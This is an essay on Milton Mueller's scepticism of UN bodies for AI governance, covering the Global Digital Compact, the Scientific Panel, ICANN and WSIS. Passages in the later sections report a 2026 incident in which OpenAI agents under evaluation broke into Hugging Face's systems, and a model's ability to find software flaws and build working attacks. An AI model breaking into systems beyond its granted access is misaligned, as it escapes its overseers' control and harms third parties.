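# Milton Mueller on international AI governance bodies and the Global Digital Compact

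## The UN's AI bodies, the Global Digital Compact and Milton Mueller

Milton Mueller is a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who studies internet governance, meaning the rules and institutions that coordinate the internet across countries. He doubts that a world body for AI makes sense, or that the United Nations is the right place to govern digital technology. Since 2023, the UN has convened an expert group on AI, adopted an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and set up two AI bodies, one to assess the science and one to host discussion among governments and others.

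Mueller trained in communication research at the University of Pennsylvania and has taught public policy at Georgia Tech since 2015, according to Mueller's *Curriculum Vitae*. He also directs the Internet Governance Project (IGP), which Tech Policy Press, in *Milton Mueller*, describes as a group of professors, postdoctoral researchers and students. He himself calls it an "advocacy policy analysis group", so it takes sides as well as doing research. His interest in AI grew out of his older subject. As he told the journalist Justin Hendrix in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future* (2025), he began in the 1980s with telecommunications policy, moved to internet policy when the internet took over the telephone networks, and now studies the "digital ecosystem", his name for the joined system of computing devices, networks, data and software. AI applications run on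 that system. He therefore treats AI governance as internet governance speeded up, with the same puzzle at its centre: the infrastructure is global and the governments are territorial. (He also holds that AI is not one technology, which bears on whether one body could govern it.)

### Multilateral and multistakeholder governance

Disputes over the UN and the internet are usually about who gets to decide. Governance is multilateral when governments decide and at most consult everyone else. It is multistakeholder when governments, companies, engineers and civil society discuss or decide together, in principle as equals.

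The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, is multilateral. States were the negotiating parties at its 2012 conference to revise the international telecommunication regulations. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that has overseen the internet's domain names since 1998, is the standard example of a multistakeholder body. Businesses, technical experts, ordinary users and governments all take part in its work, and no treaty among states created it. Mueller gave Hendrix an example of what equality can mean in practice. At NETmundial, a conference hosted by Brazil, speakers queued in separate lines for government, business and civil society, and people from each line took turns at the microphone.

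The two approaches clashed at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process that began in 2003 and held summits in Geneva and Tunis. The US government still had final authority over ICANN, and other governments questioned why one state should have a power that the rest lacked. The summit did not settle the dispute, and the US gave up its role years later, under President Obama. WSIS led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN-hosted meeting for discussion that is open to all stakeholders and has no power to make rules. UN member states reviewed the WSIS process in December 2025.

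### An IPCC for AI and an international AI agency

Proposals for a world AI body multiplied in 2023. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, trace them to that spring, when the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. An AI agency modeled on it would have powers of its own and might set rules for the most capable systems, inspect their developers or license them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea soon afterwards.

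Within months, other people were suggesting different models, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. An IPCC for AI would tell governments what the research on AI shows and where experts disagree, but it would have no say over what anybody builds. The two proposals are easy to confuse because supporters of either may ask for "a global body for AI", but a government could welcome an IPCC for AI and still refuse entry to an agency's inspectors.

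### The High-level Advisory Body on AI

On 26 October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months to analyse how the world might govern AI and to make recommendations. He selected its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from government, companies and civil society, and served in a personal capacity. From the beginning, the terms of reference allowed the second of the group's two reports to include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timing of an agency.

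In its interim report of December 2023, the group set out guiding principles, including that AI governance should serve the public interest and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also listed functions that international institutions might need to perform. Klein and Patrick noticed that the members already assumed there would be several institutions but left open how closely to tie them together. In the months of consultation that followed, the group received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with over 500 experts.

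The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report is a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. By December 2026, the UN had acted most fully on three of the report's seven recommendations, those for a panel, a dialogue and an office.

| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted it to do | Nearest UN step by December 2026 |
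|---|---|---|
| International scientific panel on AI | Report yearly on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, with extra reports on new risks | Scientific Panel, created in August 2025 |
| Policy dialogue on AI governance | Bring governments and stakeholders together twice a year to compare practice and share serious incidents voluntarily | Global Dialogue, created in August 2025, which meets once a year |
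| AI standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and find the gaps | Call in the Compact for standards bodies to collaborate |
| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer expertise, computing power and training data | Support in the Compact for partnerships on training and access |
| Global fund for AI | Help pay for computing, data and models where countries lack them | Secretary-General's report on voluntary financing, July 2025 |
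| Global AI data framework | Set shared definitions and principles for AI training data | Request in the Compact for a working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other proposals and advise the Secretary-General | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose remit is wider than AI |

The Advisory Body did not "currently" recommend an international AI agency, but it said such an agency might issue safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations and coordinate the response to emergencies. It also named developments that could justify moving towards one, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, or the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state.

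### The Global Digital Compact

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. The compact is a set of political commitments, not a treaty. Its fifth objective is devoted to AI, but most of the text concerns other subjects, including internet access, online safety and data.

In that part of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states undertake to:

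- assess where AI is heading and promote scientific understanding of it;
- help different countries' approaches to AI governance work together;
- build the capacity of developing countries to use, develop and govern AI;
- promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems.

These are broad aims, and each state decides how to pursue them. States' firmest promises were to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a global dialogue on AI governance, both "within the United Nations".

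States distinguished carefully between countries and stakeholders in AI governance, calling for the "full and equal representation of all countries" but the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders". They were more explicit about the internet, saying that its governance must remain global and multi-stakeholder and that the IGF is the primary platform for discussing it. How far governments control UN digital processes in practice is disputed separately.

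States also asked the Secretary-General to propose an office to coordinate digital work across the UN system, building on the staff and budget of his existing Envoy on Technology. That office is now the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* describes its staff's job as advising senior UN officials, arranging policy discussions and coordinating the agencies. They do not regulate companies or states.

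### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact left the design of the two new bodies to later negotiation, which took almost a year. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created both bodies and confined them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees may not serve, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it can issue shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. The mandate gives it no authority to inspect laboratories, license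 models or instruct governments.

Of the two models from 2023, the UN has come much closer to building an IPCC for AI. The Panel differs from the IPCC in that its members are individual experts rather than governments. The UN has built nothing resembling an international AI agency.

More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the 40 seats, and the ITU, ODET and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres. On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed everyone he recommended, for a term ending on 11 February 2029. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the result was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, as the United Nations reported in *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

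The Panel first met in New York on 3 March 2026. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and the journalist Maria Ressa; the resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel's preliminary report was ready on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which range from the science of AI and its economic effects to security, human rights and child safety. A first thematic brief followed on 21 September. The brief, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), deals with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

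The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. Unlike the Panel, it has no members. The meeting includes a plenary for all stakeholders and a segment for senior government figures, and the Panel presents its report there. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. Participants can compare national practices and look for agreement, but the resolution gives the meeting no power to bind anyone.

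Governments launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025 and held the first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, and ODET counted more than 3,000 participants and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. The Center on International Cooperation notes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the session produced an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". Two were that AI holds promise for development if countries also weigh the risks, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who can build AI, govern it and benefit from it.

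The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because, besides writing a summary, they must consult governments and try to reach "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance.

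Whatever they agree will feed into a high-level review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, where states may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, worked on creating both bodies. He told Stokel-Walker in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that the review is the only scheduled point at which states could give them "more teeth", though any government can bring a new resolution on AI to the Assembly before then.

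## Should there be an IPCC or an international agency for AI?

Mueller has dismissed the UN's work on AI as a whole. He told Hendrix in 2025 that the UN "never really has been relevant" to the main debates on digital policy, and that with its "AI initiatives" and the Global Digital Compact it was trying to "manufacture some kind of relevance". But he did not mention the High-level Advisory Body, an IPCC for AI or an international AI agency in that interview or in the abstracts of his papers on AI governance. His view of each is therefore an inference from his wider argument, which is a much stronger objection to an agency than to a panel.

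The Internet Governance Project (IGP) called the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments outside the UN system, a "flashy failure of multilateral global governance". In 2023 it criticized a US executive order on AI in an item headed "AI Governance: Empty Gestures?", part of its *Dispatches from the evolving digital political economy*. IGP thought the order's hopes for global governance were "confused" because governments' political, military and economic interests diverge. It also complained that AI experts were ignoring "collaboration and coordination structures" through which companies and governments could handle narrow cross-border problems, so it did want some international cooperation on AI.

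### Mueller's argument that governing AI means governing computing

In a conference draft, Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, went so far as to reject "AI" as a useful name for the thing that governments want to govern. A peer-reviewed paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, followed in April 2025, according to Georgia Tech's *Milton L Mueller*. The draft's abstract and the published one, which The Living Library reproduces, give the argument in roughly five steps:

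1. "AI" is a label for many different machine-learning applications, which all run on one digital ecosystem of devices, networks, data and software.
2. The problems that people blame on AI are older than chatbots. Mueller's three case studies concern large machine-learning applications that arrived with the internet and raised the same public worries.
3. The problems vary with the application, so rules should too.
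4. No clear line separates AI applications from the rest of computing. Anyone who wants authority over AI in general therefore needs authority over all four parts of the ecosystem.
5. No single state has that authority, and attempts to acquire it will either fail or centralise power to an extraordinary degree.

Mueller concludes that governing AI "means total control of distributed computing". As evidence, he examined five recent proposals for governing AI to see which of the ecosystem's four parts each would have to control. He found that real attempts to govern AI's capabilities need control of all four. He prefers rules for specific applications, which he expects to work better and leave people freer.

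The history in this argument is useful, and it is a fair warning against laws that treat a grammar checker like a weapon. But the argument is weak where it infers that governing AI means controlling all of computing because AI depends on all of computing. An aviation authority can ground an airliner without running the aluminium industry. An AI regulator might regulate only the largest models, or the data centres that train them, and not other computers.

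Lennart Heim, who researches the role of computing power in AI policy, made a case of this kind at the Internet Governance Project's (IGP) 2024 workshop, "Does AI Need Governance?". According to IGP's hostile summary, he argued that controlling the global distribution of computing power would give a central authority leverage over which AI systems get built. IGP replied that computing power had been growing exponentially for more than 50 years, and that until recently everyone had thought this was good. That is a poor answer to Heim, because decades of harmless growth in ordinary computing are weak evidence about the safety of the largest AI systems.

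The Internet Governance Project (IGP) has since made a better objection, in a 2026 post observing that US export controls on advanced chips seem to have strengthened China's commitment to self-reliance. If so, a regulator that restricts access to chips gives the states it excludes a reason to build their own. Mueller raised a related difficulty when he told Hendrix that once a developer releases an open-source model, anyone can copy it, whatever governments later decide. His example was the Chinese company DeepSeek.

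Two other speakers at the workshop doubted that AI models were the right thing to regulate. Dean Ball thought rules for models were premature, though he did not oppose them in principle. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that nobody can find safety "in" a model, because its dangers depend on who uses it, for what, and on whom. Strait's point supports Mueller's preference for regulating uses, provided regulators can tell those uses apart.

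### The fear of artificial general intelligence

Mueller thinks much of the demand for sweeping control comes from fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled meaning. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Mueller criticizes the more dramatic idea of an autonomous, all-powerful machine that might wipe out humanity. He first circulated his paper on the subject in 2024 and published a version in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025.

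The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) lists three fallacies Mueller finds in such scenarios. The first is the belief that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. The second is anthropomorphism, which attributes goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines. The third is the assumption that a machine with "superior calculating intelligence" could also dominate people.

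This matters for world bodies because the size of the danger determines how much control seems reasonable. Inspecting every large data centre on Earth is a modest precaution if a runaway machine could kill everyone, but an enormous, unjustified intrusion if that machine is a myth. Participants at IGP's workshop agreed that policymakers should stop citing human extinction as a reason for regulating machine learning. Strait accepted that autonomous AGI is a myth but showed that people with an agenda can still use the term. His example was a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, under which OpenAI might be able to deny Microsoft its technology if OpenAI built an AGI.

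Evidence from 2026 challenges some parts of Mueller's case more than others. Axios reports that one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made major gains across science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, also a general-purpose model, was remarkably good at breaking into software, and attributed this to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" in a statement that Info-Tech Research Group quotes. Mueller can still deny that such a model has a mind like a person's, but a regulator needs only an identifiable product with many uses. The existence of such products weakens his claim that "AI" is merely a label for a collection of separate applications.

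Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism has also lost some force. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a failure of control whether or not the agents have desires. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its development work in response, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Mueller's point about superior calculation is stronger. Breaking into one company is far from ruling the world, and those who fear the second still have to explain how the first would lead to it.

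IGP's position has not changed much. Another of its 2026 posts asked whether people are "unleashing dangerous forces" or "just making computers and software do a lot of new things", which summarizes Mueller's distributed-computing argument. In June IGP pointed out that three years had passed since the first call to pause large AI experiments and "humans are still around". This is a weak reply to people worried about systems that no one had yet built, though it would be a good one to somebody who had predicted extinction by 2026. It also came before the Hugging Face break-in.

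### An international AI agency

Mueller argues most clearly against an agency's powers when he discusses a different proposal, a worldwide pause in AI development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) quotes the passage from his 2025 paper. He argues that a pause would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The US, Israel, China, the European Union, Russia and India are unlikely to trust one another that far, or to open their best software and hardware to foreign inspectors. Each would gain by cheating while the others paused, and even if a large state were caught, the others could not force it to stop. An effective pause would also require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide".

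An agency that inspected or licensed developers would need much the same access, so the same objection applies. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that the nuclear precedent could inspire a new forum on AI risk if other diplomacy fails. But an analyst named Enderle told SiliconANGLE that decentralised computing, private data centres and algorithmic research are far harder to track than nuclear facilities.

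An AI agency would also differ politically from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose fullest inspections apply to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agency would have to start with the US and China, because the most capable systems are in their territory, and would need a concession from them that the nuclear powers never made.

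Still, rival states set up nuclear inspections during the Cold War despite their distrust of one another. Mueller's reasoning is good evidence that an AI agency would be hard to create now, but it does not show that states would still refuse after a serious accident. In the Hendrix interview, he allowed that the UN could matter if powerful states chose to create a treaty through it, though he saw no sign that they would.

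In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, and promised research on the systems needed to make a pause credible. IGP replied that designing such a system is easy compared with getting rival states to commit to it. It had learned this from campaigning for a neutral international organisation to establish who was behind cyberattacks. Having to share data and risk a competitive advantage would make states even less willing to commit.

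That experience complicates the objection about concentrated power, because IGP wanted an international organisation to do the sensitive job of investigating cyberattacks. Investigating accidents, one of the functions that the High-level Advisory Body listed for a possible AI agency, is similar work. An agency limited to that work would need evidence from the companies involved, but not control of the world's chips, networks and data. Mueller's warning applies much better to an agency that licenses models or enforces a ban.

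Power over AI can be concentrated even without a world agency. Two days before Anthropic's proposal, a US executive order told federal agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered" frontier models. Developers may then voluntarily give the government confidential access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. IGP saw this as the start of a militarised AI policy and recalled the US government's decades of trying to keep strong encryption from civilians. Anyone who shares that worry has to compare a world agency with what national security officials are already doing, because the alternative to an agency may not be a free market.

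### An IPCC for AI

Most of Mueller's criticism does not apply to an IPCC for AI. The UN's Scientific Panel only assesses evidence and controls none of the four parts of the digital ecosystem Mueller describes, so the charge of "total control" is wrong in its case.

Mueller's claim that AI is not one subject does apply to the Panel. Its first report, as described in DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), covers seven areas in 50 pages, or about seven pages each. One area covers health, education, science and agriculture, and another covers culture, personal freedom and child protection. Mueller could fairly question how much a minister of agriculture will learn from a share of seven pages. The remedy is to divide the work by use or by problem, as the Panel did in its brief on the Hugging Face incident.

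The report also contains the best argument for having a panel, which is that policymakers need evidence before they take consequential decisions, and the evidence may come too late to help. This applies to the rules Mueller favours as well as the ones he opposes. A ministry drafting a law on medical software has to know what the software can do and how often it fails, and many governments cannot find that out on their own. If the fear of AGI does rest on fallacies, an assessment by 40 independent experts is also a reasonable place to expose them.

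Mueller might answer that the experts could just as easily lend authority to the fear, and that a panel is a first step towards an agency. The second worry has some basis, since when states review the Compact they could give the Panel the "teeth" that Oweke mentioned. But they would have to agree on them first, and Mueller himself says they agree on very little.

The comparison with climate science also has limits unrelated to concentrated power. Climate researchers share a great deal of public data about changes that take decades, while much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies that build it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a 244-page account of the model but did not make the model generally available. Anthropic expected equivalent capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, so a panel that reports once a year might describe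 a danger only after it had become common.

The climate model includes a treaty as well as the IPCC, and the Internet Governance Project (IGP) once wanted a similar treaty for the internet. Between the two WSIS summits, IGP published a paper by John Mathiason calling for an international framework convention, in which states agree on principles and procedures first and leave detailed obligations for later. Mathiason compared the disputes over the internet with those over climate change in the 1980s, which led to the UN's climate convention. Mueller did not write the paper, but in 2007 he published an article with Mathiason and Hans Klein on principles and norms for a new internet regime.

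A convention among states goes well beyond an expert panel, and IGP called the proposal one of its most significant contributions to WSIS. The group was therefore willing at that time to consider both the climate analogy and a treaty. One possible reason for the change is that the internet dispute centred on domain names and addresses, which someone can list and administer, whereas Mueller thinks "AI" has no clear boundaries. Another is that he now regards the major states as too nationalistic to build global institutions together, which would count against an internet convention today as much as an AI one.

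### Facial recognition and software flaws

Police use of facial recognition is very well suited to Mueller's approach. Officers might compare a picture from a shop camera with a database of driving-licence photographs and get the wrong name from the software. A legislature can require a warrant for the search, forbid arrests based on a match alone, demand tests of the error rate and limit how long the police keep the pictures. These rules bind a police force that the state already controls, and none depends on who trained the software or how many chips it took. In a 2023 item, IGP complained that the US executive order ignored facial recognition, "a specific application with known uses and risks". The item's writer had just been through face scans at the borders of the US, Taiwan and Japan. An international agency would add little here, though an IPCC-style panel might at least compare error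 rates.

Software flaws are a much harder case. Anthropic (2026) reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026), a scan of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen problems, one of them 27 years old. The model could also turn a known flaw in Linux into a working attack in under a day, for less than $2,000.

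Rules about uses are difficult to apply to the search for software flaws, because defenders and attackers begin with the same search. A regulator cannot permit one and forbid the other until someone acts on the results. Most countries already outlaw breaking into computers, but these laws are hard to enforce when the intruder is abroad. Rather than rely on them, Anthropic restricted the model itself through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Mueller's application-by-application approach does not provide this kind of control over a general capability.

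Glasswing gives little support to the case for a nuclear-style agency, however. By May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) identifies the new bottleneck as verifying, disclosing and patching them. IGP had expected this. It cited tests by Team Atlanta, a group of university and industry researchers, in which even the best AI set-up produced wrong repairs that passed every automated check about 20% of the time. Catching these errors takes people who know the code, such as Apple's engineers or the maintainers of Linux, so an international agency's inspectors could not do it.

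IGP was still uneasy about the programme. One company finds the flaws, coordinates their disclosure and decides who may use the model, three jobs that the older bug-hunting market divided among independent parties. Every launch partner Anthropic named is headquartered in the US. The company later added about 150 organisations after consulting the US government, among others, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A hospital or power company outside the US may depend on the same software but have had no say in who received the warning first. The programme concentrated power in the way Mueller feared, though on a small scale and without a UN agency.

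IGP regards Glasswing as a temporary club that will stop making sense once other developers have equally capable models. It wants a lasting network to take over, managing disclosure and handling cases where several parties find the same flaw. Precedents include the Conficker Working Group, a coalition formed to fight a computer worm. Such a network could share the work among people who understand the software, and it fits what IGP asked for in 2023, but it could not compel a developer to take part. Mueller conceded to Hendrix that private multistakeholder institutions do not seem able to impose "hard forms of regulation", that agreement among states does not seem likely either, and that he did not know where the answer would come from.

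## States, stakeholders and the Global Digital Compact

Even if the UN's job is sensible, Mueller believes it has the wrong people in charge because it is multilateral. He contrasts it with ICANN, which has managed the internet's names and numbers without government oversight since 2016.

### The end of US control over ICANN

Mueller tells ICANN's history in his May 2025 book, *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace*, and discussed it with Hendrix. In 1997 the Clinton administration announced that it did not want national regulators or intergovernmental organisations such as the ITU to run the internet. It invited the internet community to form a non-profit corporation instead, which became ICANN. ICANN's early record weakened the case for self-government. Its leaders delayed the election of board members for three years, cut the number of elected seats, sidelined the critics who won them and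 then abolished the elections. Few people trusted the corporation, so the US government kept its authority over it.

Other governments attacked this arrangement at the ITU's 2012 conference because the US advocated multistakeholder governance while keeping a special power for itself. The next year, Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance made that power even harder to defend. In 2014 the US announced that it would give up the power on condition that ICANN became accountable to the people who depend on it. ICANN rewrote its bylaws to meet this condition. Opponents such as Senator Ted Cruz warned that Russia and China would gain control of the internet, but the transfer went through in 2016.

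Mueller thinks this proves that people outside government can run critical infrastructure and keep it largely out of international conflicts. His best evidence is that ICANN refused to remove Russian domain names after the invasion of Ukraine. He calls the ending only "moderately happy", according to Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*. ICANN makes policy slowly, and the attempted sale of the .org registry raised doubts about its accountability. Even so, he wants people worried about AI to consider similar arrangements before turning to national governments.

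The Internet Governance Project (IGP) has itself given a reason to doubt that the lesson carries over. Its *The Disappointing NETmundial+10* (2024) recommended asking what an institution governs, how it governs, and who does the governing. These questions are easy to answer for the regional registries that hand out internet addresses. The registries keep each address unique, their members vote, and other networks will not send traffic to an address missing from the register. AI developers don't need to be in any register. The US government could also insist on reform at ICANN because it had something ICANN wanted, and nobody has comparable leverage over the world's AI developers. The 2016 transfer is therefore good evidence that a non-state body can coordinate people who need coordination, but much weaker evidence that one can restrain an unwilling company.

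### NETmundial+10 and the word "multistakeholder"

That IGP article is about a meeting held in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024 for the tenth anniversary of NETmundial. ICANNWiki attributes the article to Mueller. IGP complained that the organisers vetted participants and that none of the main committee's chairs was North American. Its more serious complaint was about a supporter's claim that "multilateral versus multistakeholder" is a false dichotomy, because multilateral processes can make room for stakeholders.

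IGP thought this defeated the purpose of the term "multistakeholder". Supporting multistakeholder governance used to mean defending bodies like ICANN against governments that wanted to control them. If a UN negotiation counts as multistakeholder because diplomats consult a few companies and charities, the label no longer protects such bodies. IGP concluded that "WSIS is over" and that appeals to multistakeholderism "don't move the needle".

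Mueller criticizes the misuse of the participatory ideal, but he also has doubts about the ideal itself. He admitted to Hendrix that he saw "a certain naivete" in the belief that more participation makes everything better. Participation takes time and money, so specialists and businesses with a financial interest do most of it.

### The Internet Governance Project's three texts of summer 2025

By 2025 the UN had two overlapping processes for digital policy, WSIS and the Compact, and was about to review WSIS, the older of the two. On 9 June the Internet Governance Project (IGP) published a background article on the rivalry between the offices behind them. The UN's digital office (ODET), which promotes the Compact, is in New York. The ITU, UNESCO and the commission that oversees WSIS are in Geneva and Paris. According to IGP's unnamed "long-time observers", ODET regards WSIS as competition,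 while the Geneva and Paris agencies fear losing control of "digital" to New York.

The agencies had lobbied governments to insist on joining the two processes, but this did not settle which would absorb the other. IGP thought both would more likely continue side by side. In that case, it suggested, discussion of the pressing problems might have to "move on from the UN".

Three days later the Internet Governance Project called for WSIS to end. Mueller published the same text under his own name on CircleID as *Should WSIS End?* He argued that the controversies behind WSIS, mostly about ICANN, were over. He said digital policy now involved chips, data and AI, and the powerful states fighting over them did not settle their conflicts in UN forums like WSIS. He also thought that putting the UN at the centre suggested to the public that non-governmental institutions needed states' approval. He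 wanted to keep the IGF but detach it from WSIS and stop giving VIPs and parliamentarians separate treatment. A white paper, *WSIS and the Future of Digital Governance*, accompanied the call.

People who thought ICANN depended on WSIS were hostile to the proposal. At a symposium in Norway that month, Alexander Klimburg argued that without WSIS there would be "no legal basis for ICANN". IGP correctly replied that ICANN's legal basis is Californian non-profit law, over which the UN has no power. Klimburg's claim that WSIS "indirectly legitimizes" ICANN is harder to dismiss, because Mueller himself assumes that the UN's approval carries some weight when he worries about what the public might conclude from UN processes.

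On 15 July the Internet Governance Project answered a UN consultation on the future of WSIS, and this time it did not ask for an ending. It asked that the Compact reinforce WSIS rather than compete with it, and that ODET support the IGF. It also proposed changes to the IGF:

- let each stakeholder community appoint its own representatives to the group that plans the meeting;
- abolish the Leadership Panel, a small group of senior figures;
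- bring parliamentarians into the main programme;
- raise half of the money from outside the UN within three years;
- move oversight of the mandate from the General Assembly to the IGF itself.

Mueller (2025), in *IGP comment on WSIS+20*, sent the submission to a civil society mailing list as "the position we took".

### Ending WSIS in June, strengthening it in July

The two positions are closer than they look. IGP predicted in *Norway's IGF Crossroads or Continuity* (30 June 2025) that the UN would renew WSIS because there was too much inertia to stop it. Since IGP expected to lose the argument over abolition, it could reasonably ask for improvements to whatever survived. Its aim for the IGF also stayed the same. In December it explained that it had meant the June call as a "wake up call" and as a way to make the IGF permanent and independent. The July proposals on money and oversight pursue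 the same independence from inside the UN.

Parts of the July submission depart from earlier positions taken by Mueller and IGP. Two weeks earlier, IGP had wanted any renewed WSIS to last five years at most, but the submission omits this limit. Mueller had told Hendrix in May that the UN was irrelevant to the main debates, yet IGP now described the UN and the IGF as "uniquely positioned" to advance the cooperation on which the digital economy depends. It even suggested that ODET convene discussions to reach consensus on norms. These were probably concessions to the officials who would read the submission. It therefore indicates what Mueller would accept, but the June texts are a better guide to his views.

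Janis Karklins, who chaired the preparations for the Tunis summit, had proposed an alternative in a comment on Mueller's CircleID article. He wrote that the UN has discontinued very few things, so it would be more realistic to merge WSIS with the Compact's implementation. IGP called this point about the UN's habits the strongest argument against its own proposal. The argument is about feasibility, and a process that can't be stopped may still not be worth attending. Still, a merger would address the duplication IGP complained about in July.

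Similarly, the Swiss official Jorge Cancio wanted a joint plan to fit the Compact into WSIS. Digital Watch's *Multistakeholder Cooperation in an Era of Increased Protectionism* (2025) records the IGF workshop on 24 June where he and Mueller spoke. Mueller said that the disputes over sovereignty and fragmentation were "fundamentally about digital free trade", and he asked whether the multistakeholder model could work in negotiations at the World Trade Organization. If he is right about trade, merging the two UN processes would not resolve those disputes.

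### The December 2025 decision

The General Assembly finished its review of WSIS on 17 December 2025. It extended the process for ten years and made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations", with a secretariat in the UN's economic and social department and funding under UN budget rules. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment October to December 2025* reports that drafts failed on 11 and 15 December, and that an overnight compromise then allowed dissenting governments to state their objections publicly if they did not ask for a vote.

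IGP had asked in July for the IGF to be made permanent and more independent, but it got only permanence. In *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), it responded to the ten-year extension with "Yawn" but took the change to the IGF seriously. As IGP saw it, a discussion that might have belonged to an independent body was now an official function of the UN bureaucracy. IGP did not claim to know whether the IGF would spread its practices through the UN or the UN would make the IGF more governmental. In *IGP Year in Review 2025* (2025), it wrote that the UN had "internalized" the conflict.

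Israel Rosas of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, saw the same decision as "a significant victory". In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, he emphasised that governments had endorsed the multistakeholder approach and given the forum a permanent mandate. Both points are true, and the forum is safer now that its mandate doesn't need renewing, but IGP was concerned about who owns it.

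Some members of the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, wanted a separate forum for governments only. They did not get it, even though governments were doing the negotiating, which suggests that states do not always get their way in the UN. The result was instead a governmental dialogue inside the IGF in which all stakeholders take part. IGP thought this "not a bad idea, if it works as intended".

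IGP objected more strongly to the 2025 document's definition of stakeholders' "respective roles" in internet governance. The definition repeats the one governments agreed on at Tunis in 2005, which reserves international public policy for governments. The document also revives the call for "enhanced cooperation" among governments, on which the UN had made little progress in twenty years. IGP argued that nobody can separate the roles in practice, because non-state bodies already make public policy when they set rules for domain names, routing or online content.

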